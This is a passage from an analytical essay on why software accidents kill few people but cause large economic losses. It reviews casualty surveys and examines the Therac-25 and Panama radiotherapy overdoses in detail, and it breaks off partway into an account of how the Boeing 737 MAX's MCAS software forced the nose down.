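# Why software accidents kill few people but cause large economic losses

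## What the records show about deaths and money lost

A software accident is an unintended event in which a fault in software or its requirements contributed significantly to harm. The harm may be physical, as when a radiotherapy machine delivers an overdose, or financial, as when an airline's computers fail and its passengers can't fly. This definition excludes deliberate attacks such as ransomware. Researchers have collected cases since at least 1985, when an online digest called the RISKS Forum began its archive, and a few have tried to total the deaths and financial losses.

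The records' totals for deaths differ by more than a factor of ten. It is clearer that most software failures hurt nobody, that the worst single accidents have killed hundreds of people, and that the costliest failures have run to billions of dollars. Nobody has a full list of failures to count from because, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), the International Labour Organization's reference work on safety at work, computer failures become public only when they are of general interest. The encyclopaedia agrees that most of them injure no one.

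### Sole cause, main cause or contributing cause

There is no agreed rule for how much software must contribute to a death before the death is attributed to it. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found that software had contributed to accidents that killed hundreds of people but was rarely the sole cause. Counting only the deaths caused solely by software therefore gives a far smaller total than counting every death to which it contributed.

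A 1995 crash in Colombia shows how much the number of deaths attributed to software depends on the counting method. An American Airlines jet descending towards Cali flew into a mountain, killing 159 people. A jury later held the maker of the flight-management system 17% responsible. The trade magazine Baseline included all 159 deaths in its list of fatalities linked to software. If only deaths with software as the sole or main cause were counted, the number would be zero, and if deaths were counted in proportion to the jury's percentage, it would be 27.

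Agreeing on what a fault is is just as hard. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) describes an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993. The designers had wanted to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, so they required that it stay off unless the wheels were turning. The aircraft aquaplaned and the wheels did not turn, so the software kept reverse thrust off, exactly as specified, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. In 2018, safety engineers were still disputing whether that makes it a software accident, in a mailing-list thread titled *A small taste of what we're up against*. One contributor wrote that more than 25,000 certified jet airliners were in service and that nobody had ascribed any loss in passenger service to a software fault. Another answered that this was true as far as public information went, but that it depended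 on what one considered a software fault, and raised the case of software that obeys a specification with a gap in it.

There is a strong case for including faulty requirements. According to the summary that the National Academies published with the 2007 study, most failures come from mistakes in working out what the software should do. The next largest group comes from designs that people find hard to use correctly, and only a tiny proportion comes from bugs in the narrow sense. From here on, "software-related death" therefore means a death to which software contributed, whether or not it was the main cause. This is the broadest of the readings, so programmers may not deserve most of the blame for a death it includes.

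### Four attempts at a count

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of technology, made an early attempt to count these deaths in his 1994 paper "Computer-related accidental death". According to a Korean reader's notes on the paper (2018), he discussed each word of the phrase (death, accidental, computer, related) separately before counting anything. He then sorted the cases into physical causes, software error, and human-computer interaction in medicine, the military, aircraft, robots and automated factories. *Some Interdisciplinary Observations* (2008), an essay on software specification, gives his total as just over 1,100 deaths up to 1994 and attributes only 3% of them to program bugs, with human misunderstandings far more common. Three per cent of 1,100 is about 33 people, so counting all computer-related deaths instead of only those caused by bugs raises the toll roughly thirtyfold.

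The total is uncertain. Sammarco (2005), writing on the safety of computerised mining equipment and similar systems, cites the same paper for 2,000 deaths, and MacKenzie conceded that his data were insufficient. It seems safest to rely on MacKenzie only for an order of magnitude and for the observation, also in the Korean notes, that design faults alone rarely caused the deaths he found.

In *Software-Related Fatal Failures*, Sycofyllos and Enoiu (2021) identified 73 fatal cases dated 1978 to 2014, about two a year, in which software was a crucial contributing factor. They drew the cases from the RISKS reports, a long-running series on computer mishaps in an engineering newsletter. For each case they recorded the number of deaths and a probable main cause (physical, software, both together, user interaction with software, or too little data to tell), and they graded the evidence as good,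 poor or controversial. They warn that the collection is not a complete count and that its causal labels are research estimates. The collection is useful mostly because its labels let a sceptic exclude the controversial cases, or everything but pure software faults, and recount.

The largest survey, *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* (Ko, Dosono and Duriseti, 2014), found that 47 of 3,977 news stories about software, or 1.2%, reported that someone had died "due partly to a software problem". At least 1,691 people died in those 47 stories. The median toll was 8 and the largest was 270, while three stories gave no figure. Plane crashes account for most of the tolls above 50. The researchers found the stories by retrieving 386,381 English-language newspaper articles from 1980 to mid-2012 that contained the word "glitch". They had tested eight search words, and "glitch" referred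 to software 60% of the time, while "bug" did so 11% of the time and mostly meant insects or illness. An algorithm grouped the articles into 58,577 stories. The researchers coded all the stories with six or more articles and a random sample of the smaller ones, 6,705 in total, of which 3,977 concerned software.

From this count, Ko and colleagues estimated that newspapers had reported about 15,000 deaths partly blamed on software since 1980. The estimate is much weaker than the count. It assumes that about 35,000 of all the stories concerned software and scales up the 1,691 deaths in proportion, multiplying them by nearly nine. But the sample deliberately included the heavily covered stories, such as an airliner crash that killed 270 people, and the stories it left out had five articles or fewer. Scaling up the death toll assumes that these little-noticed stories were as deadly as the famous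 ones, which would mean that about eight more disasters with 270 dead went almost unreported in the world's English-language press. The omitted stories no doubt include some deaths, in ones and twos, so the true total for "glitch" stories must be somewhat above 1,691, but it is probably much closer to that figure than to 15,000.

The phrase "due partly" is a separate difficulty, because the coders recorded what journalists wrote, and Ko and colleagues acknowledge that journalists speculate about causes. One story, about Toyota's recall of the Prius for a brake fault that needed a software change, attributed 102 deaths to "this and other problems with sudden acceleration". Another, a 2008 story counted among those involving injury, described a disappointed crowd that fought the police after a large television screen failed to show a football match. There are also errors that lower the count,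 since an article about a fatal crash may well avoid a word as light as "glitch", and the survey covered only the English-language press.

The coders found permanent loss of money, goods or data in 498 stories, more than ten times the number with a death. In a random sample of 100 stories, 28 stated a sum, and these ran from $625 to $7 billion, with a median of $7.7 million. The largest loss was about 900 times the median, whereas the largest death toll was about 34 times its median. The sample of sums is small, and newspapers are more likely to print startling figures, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that financial losses extend much further above the typical case than death tolls do.

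In a more recent survey, *FAIL*, Anandayuvaraj, Tewari and colleagues (2024) conclude that the consequences of software failure have grown more severe, and their figures appear to support this. They used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to do the reading that had taken human coders about 1,000 hours. The system searched 11 news outlets for the years 2010 to 2022 and found 2,457 distinct failures. Of these, 5% involved deaths (1.2% in the older survey), 13% physical harm (1%) and 66% loss of property (12.5%).

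The percentages do not show that software has become more dangerous since 1980, although it may have, because the two surveys have different denominators. The FAIL system discarded more than a third of the relevant articles because they lacked enough detail to analyze the failure, and a website outage of an hour is the kind of event that gets only a few sentences. The older survey drew on 6,882 news sources, including trade magazines, while FAIL used a few large outlets that tend to cover large events. About half of FAIL's incidents also involved someone who intended harm, and "hack" was one of its most productive search words. Hacking often causes property loss, but it falls outside the definition of an accident. The coding also contains some error. On the field that records consequences, the model missed 14% of the facts that two human checkers had settled on, and the checkers themselves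 had agreed only 65% of the time.

### The missing bodies

Accident records attribute fewer deaths to software faults than we would expect if such faults really threatened lives. In *The 520’th post*, written for the tenth anniversary of his software engineering blog, Derek Jones observed that in those ten years no accident killing 100 or more people "has been attributed to faults in software". Until one was, he wrote, software engineering would have "a dead bodies problem". In a 2005 essay on the same blog, Jones reported that he had searched British accident statistics for deaths attributed to software and found none. He also searched the database of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates every American aviation accident, and read all 44 reports from January 2000 to August 2005 that contained the word "software". He found no accident that investigators had attributed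 to software. By his figures, the best-known case, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, killed fewer people over 19 months than then died on British roads in a day.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, now meet Jones's condition of 100 deaths, but they barely change the comparison with roads. Jones offered several explanations for why so few deaths were known, including that software faults are difficult to reproduce, which makes proof hard to get, and that procedures and equipment outside the software catch dangerous faults before they kill anyone. He also asked whether the deaths might be "'hidden' away in ones and twos within other causes".

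Some deaths related to software probably go unrecorded. Jackson pointed out in 2009 that American road-safety officials recorded every fatal accident, then about 40,000 a year, while no government agency was responsible for recording fatal accidents related to software. This gap matters most for medical devices. Over the 20 years to 2005, the US Food and Drug Administration recorded almost 30,000 deaths from device failures, and separate studies found that about 8% of device recalls were for software. These figures can't be combined to estimate deaths from software, because nothing shows that software accounts for the same share of deaths as of recalls. Jackson says only that the software share is unclear, and that perhaps one device failure in 40 is reported.

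Thomas and Thimbleby (2018), in *Computer Bugs in Hospitals*, did venture a number: 880 deaths a year. They began with a study that put the preventable errors contributing to a patient's death in American hospitals at 440,000 a year. Scaling from the population of the United States (325 million) to that of the United Kingdom (65 million) gave them 88,000. They then assumed that 1% of these events involved defects or inefficiencies in computer systems, and that such events were as likely to kill as any other. One per cent of 88,000 is 880. (They give the result for England, though the population they used was that of the whole United Kingdom.)

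They call the 1% conservative, but no one has measured it. In the studies they cite, the computer-related share of reported incidents ranges from 0.2% in one Australian state to almost 25% for medication errors in an American database. Their starting figure is also open to doubt. It counts only deaths, yet it is about eight times the 10,800 events a year that the official British reporting system recorded as causing death or serious harm.

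| Assumed computer-related share | Of 88,000 deaths (scaled from the US study) | Of 10,800 deaths or serious harms (official UK reports) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 176 | 22 |
| 1% | 880 | 108 |
| 25% | 22,000 | 2,700 |

A range of 22 to 22,000 deaths is too wide to be much of an estimate, but Thomas and Thimbleby do establish why any such deaths would be hard to detect. The patients are already ill, and death certificates do not mention error as a possible cause. When someone notices a mistake, people usually blame the nurse or doctor, and few clinicians have the training to recognise that a computer misled them. While preparing their talk, the two lecturers tried the health service's website for reporting incidents, and it returned errors.

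Deaths of this kind can still show up in statistics as excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected for the same place and season had the event not happened. Thomas and Thimbleby cite a study of a children's ward before and after the hospital introduced a computer system from a major supplier. Before the change, 39 of 1,394 patients died (2.8%). Afterwards, 36 of 548 died (6.6%). At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died, so the excess is about 21. A doctor looking at any one of the 36 deaths would have had little reason to suspect the software. However, this is a before-and-after comparison in one place, and other things may have changed at the same time.

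*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the British health secretary disclosed in 2018 that many women aged 68 to 71 had not received invitations to a last breast-cancer screening. Officials estimated that between 135 and 270 of them may have had their lives shortened. The final inquiry traced the problem to a mismatch between how the service's specifications expressed age and how the computer system defined it. The accident statistics that Jones searched would never include these women, because they died, or will die, of cancer.

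His search was therefore bound to undercount deaths, and it doesn't show that software kills almost nobody. The missed deaths happen one at a time and seem to have other causes, so they are a reason to raise the total by an unknown amount, but not to expect that large disasters went unnoticed.

### How a fault reaches people and money

Software has no mass, heat or voltage, so it can physically harm people only through the things it controls or through the information it gives them. This principle has long been associated with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. In the first case, software needs a physical actuator, a device through which it acts on matter, such as a motor, a valve, a radiation beam or an aircraft's control surface. In the second, it needs a human intermediary, who must read, accept or carry out the software's output before anything happens. Jackson describes this as a chain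 of events that runs from the instructions in the code, through the signals of peripheral devices, to the physical effect.

Harm can stop at any link in that chain. For example, a pilot may disbelieve a display, or a hardware interlock may cut the power. An interlock is a physical device that blocks a dangerous action whatever the software commands. Leveson notes in *Safeware* that the Therac-20 radiotherapy machine had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, and that its successor, the Therac-25, relied more on software for the same functions. The FAIL figures loosely fit this principle. About 15% of FAIL incidents involved a system with a physical side, and roughly a quarter of those led to physical harm, compared with about a tenth of the rest. However, the category of physical systems was broad and included a parking payment machine that overcharged drivers.

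A simple breakdown helps in comparing one accident with another. It comes from no published survey, and its purpose is to show where a death toll gets cut down:

*deaths = failures before the fault is stopped × people exposed per failure × chance that nobody and nothing intervenes × chance that exposure kills*

Suppose a fault in an airliner would cause 100 failures before engineers fixed it, each with 200 people on board. If crews or backup systems prevented a crash in all but one case in a thousand, and a crash killed half the people on board, the expected toll would be 100 × 200 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 10 deaths. If crews and backups could not prevent any crashes, the formula would give 10,000 deaths. But airlines would stop flying the aircraft after the first few crashes, so there would be perhaps two failures and about 200 deaths. Faults that kill visibly tend to get stopped, which partly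 explains why the worst accidents on record have killed hundreds rather than thousands, and why a fault in a hospital can continue for years when nobody recognises its victims.

The third factor mattered most in an accident that the National Research Council called perhaps the most serious software-related near miss up to that time. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. On 14 September 2004, a countdown timer in the software of an air traffic control centre at Palmdale, California, reached zero and shut the system down. Controllers lost voice contact with every aircraft above 13,000 feet over a wide area of southern California and neighbouring states, and the backup failed within a minute of starting. Officials knew of the bug and had ordered a restart every 30 days as a temporary fix, but staff had not carried it out. At least five times, aircraft came closer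 together than the rules allow. Collision-avoidance equipment on board the aircraft kept them apart, and nobody died.

The factors in the formula are not independent, and treating them as if they were gives misleading results. Ko and colleagues recount that when a software problem disabled tornado warnings in Paducah, Kentucky, in 2005, residents had been relying entirely on automated telephone calls to tell them when to leave. The same failure exposed people to danger and removed their means of escaping it. The number of failures can also jump suddenly when many units share a fault that can make them all fail in the same way, known as a common-mode fault. Between 1990 and 2000, manufacturers recalled more than 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators for faults in their built-in software, which put many patients at risk together even though each device could harm only the person who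 wore it.

Nothing in the breakdown limits the toll to a few hundred, either. The National Research Council thought that the potential for thousands of deaths lay with hazardous materials, above all in nuclear and chemical plants, where software monitors and controls the processes. It cited a Tennessee plant whose own worst-case scenario was a cloud of sulphur dioxide that would threaten 60,000 people with death or serious injury. No disaster on the scale of Bhopal or Chernobyl had involved software when the committee wrote, but that record covered a rather short period and doesn't rule out a future disaster.

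Financial losses add up across everyone affected, however small each person's share. If 50 million people each lose $10, the total is $500 million, even if none of them was ever in danger. If 50 million people each wait an hour, the waits don't add up to a death in the same way, unless people are waiting for something like an ambulance. In that case, a small chance of dying, spread over a great many people, produces a few deaths that are hard to trace. Financial losses also don't require an actuator, because they start when the system stops or books the wrong amount. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but nobody can recover a lost day of trading.

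Estimates of money lost need as much care as the death counts because they do not all measure the same thing. Direct financial loss, the measure that suits single accidents, is the revenue lost and extra costs borne by those an event hits, before insurance and wider effects. Totals for whole economies cover something else and are much larger. Bernardi and colleagues cite estimates that software bugs cost the American economy $60 billion a year in 2002 and that American software failures cost $1.56 trillion in 2022. Some of this 26-fold rise comes from growth in software, and surely a good deal comes from changes in what the estimators included. They also cite a Tricentis report's estimate that 606 failures caused $1.7 trillion in losses, an average of $2.8 billion per failure. The median loss in the newspaper survey was $7.7 million. A few enormous failures can pull an average far above a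 median, but the Tricentis figure probably also covers much more than direct loss. Bernardi and colleagues are arguing for more spending on mathematical proof that programs are correct, and large totals support that argument.

Comparing deaths with financial losses requires a monetary value for preventing a death. Government agencies use a figure called the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they assign to preventing one expected death when they weigh costs and benefits. It is not a price on any particular person. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to eliminate a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life for that group is $10 million.

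## Radiotherapy overdoses: Therac-25 and Panama

Radiotherapy destroys tumours with radiation that also destroys healthy tissue, so even a machine that works correctly can kill a patient if it delivers the wrong dose. The Therac-25 and Panama overdoses did the same kind of damage, but software played a different part in each. In the Therac-25 accidents of 1985 to 1987, software controlled the beam itself. In Panama in 2000 and 2001, software only calculated how long the beam should stay on, and staff set that time on a machine that worked correctly. Doses below are in gray, a unit of the energy that radiation deposits in tissue. An ordinary radiotherapy session delivers about 2 gray, and 5 gray to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it.

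### Two software faults in one machine

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed 11 Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current, because a cone-shaped filter that evened out the beam also absorbed most of it. A turntable moved either scanning magnets into the beam's path to spread the electrons, or the target and filter for X-rays. In a third position it held only a mirror, and staff lined up the patient using an ordinary light in place of the beam. If the X-ray current flowed while the target and filter were out of the beam's path, the patient received a narrow beam roughly 100 times too strong.

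Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe two separate software faults that had this result. One of them caused both overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. It was a race condition, which means that the outcome depended on the order in which tasks running at the same time happened to finish. It worked like this:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, out of habit, and moved the cursor to the bottom line of the screen. The program recorded that data entry was complete.
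2. The program looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator saw the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom line, all within those eight seconds.
4. The program should have detected the edit and started again. But it looked for edits only while a certain flag was on, and a timing routine switched the flag off after the first of several magnets. Later edits had no effect on the beam settings.
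5. A different task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam settings were still those for X-rays, and nothing in the program compared the two.

The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready". When the operator turned on the beam for the first Tyler patient, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 165 to 250 gray in less than a second, over an area of about a centimetre. His doctors had prescribed 1.8 gray across his upper back. The radiation had overwhelmed the detectors that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading.

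The centre's manuals did not explain Malfunction 54. *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later account of the accidents, adds that AECL had expected such messages to appear only during its own development work. The machine also classed the fault as minor, so a single keystroke would clear it. The operator, who was used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key, and a second burst hit the patient as he was getting up to look for help. She could neither see nor hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

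The other fault, a counter overflow, caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. Before each treatment, a setup routine ran several hundred times while it waited for the rest of the machine. Each pass added one to a variable, and the program checked the turntable's position whenever the variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold no number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had put the turntable in the mirror position to line up the patient, and he gave the "set" command during one of those passes. The beam came on at full energy with neither the target nor the scanning magnets in place. The display showed no dose, so he tried again. The patient may have received 80 to 100 gray instead of 0.86. AECL repaired the fault by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value.

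### The interlocks that the Therac-20 kept

The previous model, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault but injured nobody. A radiotherapy school at the University of Chicago trained its students on one, and the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class arrived, then stopped for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he experimented and found that the students were triggering the same bug by editing the screen in unusual ways. Independent circuits in the Therac-20 prevented the beam from turning on, so the students lost some time but their patients were in no danger.

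Accident records rarely contain such a good comparison. The two machines shared a bug, and Borger's students probably triggered it more often than experienced operators did, so the difference in outcome came from the hardware. In the breakdown of deaths given earlier, the hardware reduced the chance that nothing intervenes to about zero.

AECL chose not to duplicate these protections in the Therac-25 because the computer could do the monitoring. Leveson and Turner link such decisions to cost and to a faith in software that was "perhaps misplaced". The company's 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors and excluded any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

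After the overdoses, AECL went back to using hardware safeguards. It added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse that was too strong, and a separate sensor for the turntable's position. A consultant to the clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, where the second overdose took place, had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses. The sensor would probably have prevented the 1987 accident at Yakima, where the turntable was in the wrong position, but it might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the operator had asked for and the beam settings were wrong. The pulse circuit protected against both faults, and against others that nobody had found, because it responded to the radiation itself, whatever the mistake in the program.

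### How many of the six died

| Patient | Estimated dose (gray) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 150–200, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 130–170 | Died of cancer in November 1985 |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Survived with scars and a minor disability |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 165–250 | Died of the overdose after five months |
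| Tyler, April 1986 | Up to about 250 in a simulation | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 80–100 | Died of complications in April 1987 |

Leveson and Turner's evidence indicates that the overdoses killed three of the six patients. The two deaths at Tyler are beyond dispute. The man who died at Yakima already had terminal cancer, but Leveson and Turner attribute his death to complications related to the overdose, and his survivors sued, claiming it had hastened his death. The Hamilton patient also died within months, but her autopsy showed that cancer had killed her. The radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a replacement.

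We get four deaths if we count everyone who died soon after an overdose, and two if we leave out the man with terminal cancer. This probably explains much of the disagreement among later accounts. Software may not have caused all six overdoses. AECL blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty switch, but could not reproduce the failure. The accident's resemblance to the 1987 overdose suggests a software fault. Nobody has established which errors were responsible at Marietta or in the first Yakima accident.

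### A wrong treatment time in Panama

Panama's National Oncology Institute treated patients with a cobalt unit, a machine that contains a radioactive source. The source gives off radiation at a known rate, so the dose depends on how long the machine leaves it uncovered. The institute's physicists calculated that time with a planning program from Multidata Systems International. The program also required the outlines of the blocks that shielded healthy tissue, which the physicists traced on a tablet.

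The program accepted at most four blocks for each direction of the beam, and one of the institute's oncologists wanted five. At first, the physicists entered four and left out the smallest, knowing that this made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they found that they could enter all the blocks as a single shape by tracing the inner edges in one loop and the outer edges in another. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), the program calculated the right treatment time if the loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice the right time if both ran clockwise. The diagram on the screen looked correct in either case, and no warning appeared.

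The team then traced one small block in a corner, where it should have had almost no effect on the middle of the beam, and got the same kind of error, so the number of blocks was not the problem. When both loops ran in the same direction, the program underestimated the dose at a depth of 10 centimetres by a factor of two and therefore doubled the treatment time. The manual did not explain how to trace a block. It stated that the calculation gave the same result whether an outline ran clockwise or counterclockwise, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that the direction mattered.

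The Panama overdoses count as a software accident under the broad definition used here, although the cause was not a simple bug like the overflow at Yakima. The program accepted a kind of input that its instructions did not cover and returned a wrong but plausible answer. This gap in the requirements is more typical of software failures than the coding errors in the Therac-25.

A manual check would have exposed the error. It consists of one multiplication for each direction of the beam:

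*dose = dose rate × field-size factor × share of the dose that reaches the tumour's depth × share that passes through the block tray × time*

The dose from the front beam in one patient's treatment in December 2000 works out to 1.77 × 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.982 × 1.51 minutes, or 1.64 gray. The other three beams bring the day's total to 4.71 gray, more than double the dose of an ordinary session. The IAEA team repeated this calculation for every affected patient. The institute's physicists checked each other's work only to make sure they had copied the numbers correctly from the computer to the patient's chart. The technologists who ran the machine might also have noticed that the front and back beams were on for about twice as long as for similar patients, who usually needed about 0.6 minutes for each.

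Doubling the daily dose more than doubles the damage, because healthy cells have less chance to repair themselves between sessions. Radiotherapists therefore convert an unusual course of treatment into the total dose that would do the same harm in ordinary sessions of 2 gray. For late injury to the intestine, the team's figures fit the standard formula:

*equivalent dose = total dose × (dose per session + 3) ÷ (2 + 3)*

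One patient had 20 sessions of 4.83 gray each, or about 97 gray in all. The equivalent dose is about 151 gray. The team observed that severe complications are common above 65 to 70 gray.

### Counting the dead in Panama

The error affected 28 patients, whom the institute was treating for cancers of the prostate and cervix. Counts of the dead differ mainly because of when people made them. When the institute's director learned of the problem in March 2001, three patients had died, possibly from an overdose, as Borrás (2006), in *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*, recounts. By the time the IAEA team arrived at the end of May, eight were dead. The team judged that radiation had probably caused at least five of these deaths and that cancer had caused one, and it could not decide about the other two. A statement by the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, gives nine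 deaths, again with five attributed to radiation. After 40 months, in about March 2004, 21 of the 28 had died, according to eWeek's *Can Software Kill?*

The toll was likely to rise above five. At these doses, radiation kills cells in the lining of the gut fairly quickly, but it also damages small blood vessels, which narrow over months and years, reducing the blood supply to the surrounding tissue. The IAEA team expected about three quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications, some of them fatal. By early 2004, 21 patients had died, but not all of these deaths can be attributed to radiation. eWeek notes that nobody knows how many of the patients would have died of their cancer anyway. If we subtract only the death that the team attributed to cancer, radiation had killed between five and 20 people. Given the team's forecast, the number is probably well above five.

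### Why each injury looked like an isolated reaction

A burn on one patient's hip is less noticeable than a plane crash because it looks like a bad reaction to treatment. In Marietta, a patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could deliver electrons without spreading them. Three days later the company's engineers told him it could not, and the patient's doctors kept sending her for treatment on the same machine. In Yakima, staff noticed parallel stripes on a patient's reddened skin and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but they did not. AECL then wrote to the hospital that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although there had been two.

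Hospitals could not easily correct this, because each had seen one injury at most. American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries from medical devices. The hospital in Tyler, however, had two overdoses in three weeks, with the same operator and the same error message. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. This took practice because the fault appeared only if they edited the screen quickly. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. By then ten months had passed since the overdose in Marietta, and five patients had received overdoses.

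AECL wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch underneath, but the accidents continued. The FDA complained that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. Nine months later, AECL had still not installed the permanent changes, which one of its managers said would have prevented the 1987 overdose in Yakima.

All the Panama cases were in one institution, yet staff still took about seven months to recognise the error. The institute's division of work probably contributed to the delay. Patients received radiation at one hospital and had check-ups at another, usually with a different oncologist from the one who had prescribed the treatment. The chart with the treatment times stayed at the first hospital, while the clinical record was at the second. In November 2000, oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea,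 a familiar side effect of pelvic radiation, and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong because they assumed the computer's treatment times were correct. They identified the error only in March 2001, after more patients had developed similar symptoms.

### What would have made the toll larger

Each failure in these accidents exposed one person. The Therac-25 had six known failures, none of the exposures was prevented, and half were fatal, so the breakdown gives 6 × 1 × 1 × 0.5, or three deaths. In Panama, the radiation had killed between 5 and 20 of the 28 patients by early 2004. The death tolls stayed small mainly because few people were exposed, and much less because anyone intervened.

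The Therac-25 could have killed more people if more machines had been in use. Eleven machines produced six overdoses in about 19 months. At the same rate, 1,100 machines would have produced 600 overdoses and about 300 deaths, as many as a very bad plane crash. But with roughly one overdose a day, even a reluctant manufacturer could not have kept denying for ten months that there were any. A pattern is easier to see when there are more cases, as long as somebody collects the reports. The fault in Panama could also have affected other hospitals, because it was in the planning program and not in the cobalt unit. The IAEA sent advisory messages to governments around the world, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the overdoses in its *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001).

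A fault can also affect more of the patients treated on a single machine. In Panama, only 28 of the roughly 500 patients treated during those months received the wrong dose, because the physicists used the new method only for some pelvic treatments. In Costa Rica in 1996, an error in calibrating a cobalt unit, not caused by software, gave more than 100 patients overdoses of about 60%, which were smaller than most of those in Panama. Johnston (2004), in *Database of radiological incidents and related events*, counts seven deaths that the radiation caused or contributed to, and mentions that some sources give 17.

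Overdoses that injure patients slowly might kill the most people, because they take longer to notice. The Therac-25 could deliver 100 times the intended dose or more, and patients felt it at once. The doubled doses in Panama took weeks or months to cause obvious harm. A smaller overdose would be harder still to detect, because radiotherapists accept complications in about 5% of patients in order to cure cancer, and a few extra cases would not stand out. Suppose that a department treats 1,000 patients a year, and that a fault raises every dose slightly and eventually kills an extra 2% of them. If nobody notices for five years, the fault will kill 100 people, although each overdose is far less dangerous than the ones at Tyler. A small enough overdose, however, kills nobody. For one patient in Panama whose total dose was about 20% too high, the IAEA team expected no catastrophic complications.

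### The people in between

Panama is strong evidence against assuming that software will cause fewer deaths when it only gives people a number, which they can refuse to act on. Most of the 28 patients completed their treatment, which usually meant 20 sessions or more, so staff had several hundred opportunities to question a treatment time. Nobody did so before patients became ill. On the counts above, the radiation in Panama killed more people than the Therac-25 did, even though the Panamanian program did not control any machine.

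While the physicists in Panama were leaving out the fifth block, they understood the error this caused, knew that it was small and chose the block that made it smallest, so they were not simply careless. They then adopted a method whose error they could not see, and could check the program's answer only against a manual calculation that their procedures did not require. The Therac-25's operators were in a similar position. They were supposed to stop treatment if something went wrong, but the display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, and one clinic had 40 stoppages for low dose rates on some days.

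A human intermediary therefore reduces the risk only if that person has some evidence that does not come from the software. The Therac-20's circuits provided such evidence because they monitored the beam directly. In Panama, some patients' severe reactions also provided it. Patients who stopped treatment early, because of these reactions or for personal reasons, received overdoses of 50 to 70% instead of 100%.

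Outside auditors can miss an error for the same reason. In February 2001, while the overdoses were continuing, auditors visited the institute and tested the planning program. They calculated treatment times for a beam with no blocks, a beam with a wedge-shaped filter and a beam with one block, then measured the doses in a tank of water. The results were within 2.1% of the prescribed doses. Nobody had told the auditors about the new way of entering blocks, and the institute had no written procedures describing it.

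## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

A fault in an airliner's flight controls endangers everyone on board, whereas a radiotherapy machine can overdose only one patient at a time. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and all 346 people on board died. On each flight, a false sensor reading caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to force the nose down repeatedly. The United States then grounded the MAX for 20 months, and other countries grounded it too. The grounding prevented further deaths but caused most of the financial loss.

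### How MCAS forced the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to lift its nose when the angle of attack was already high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, which means that it loses lift. Boeing added MCAS to counteract the tendency by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail whose angle tips the nose up or down. Pilots call this adjustment trim. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigators, the original version worked like this:

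1. MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor exceeded a threshold.
2. It turned the stabilizer to push the nose down. On the accident flights, the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds.
3. When the reading fell below the threshold, it turned the stabilizer back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

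If the sensor was stuck on a high reading, MCAS never moved the stabilizer back, and it started again each time the pilots stopped trimming. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position. According to a review of the aircraft by the American regulator, the FAA (2020), the commands could therefore add up until pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

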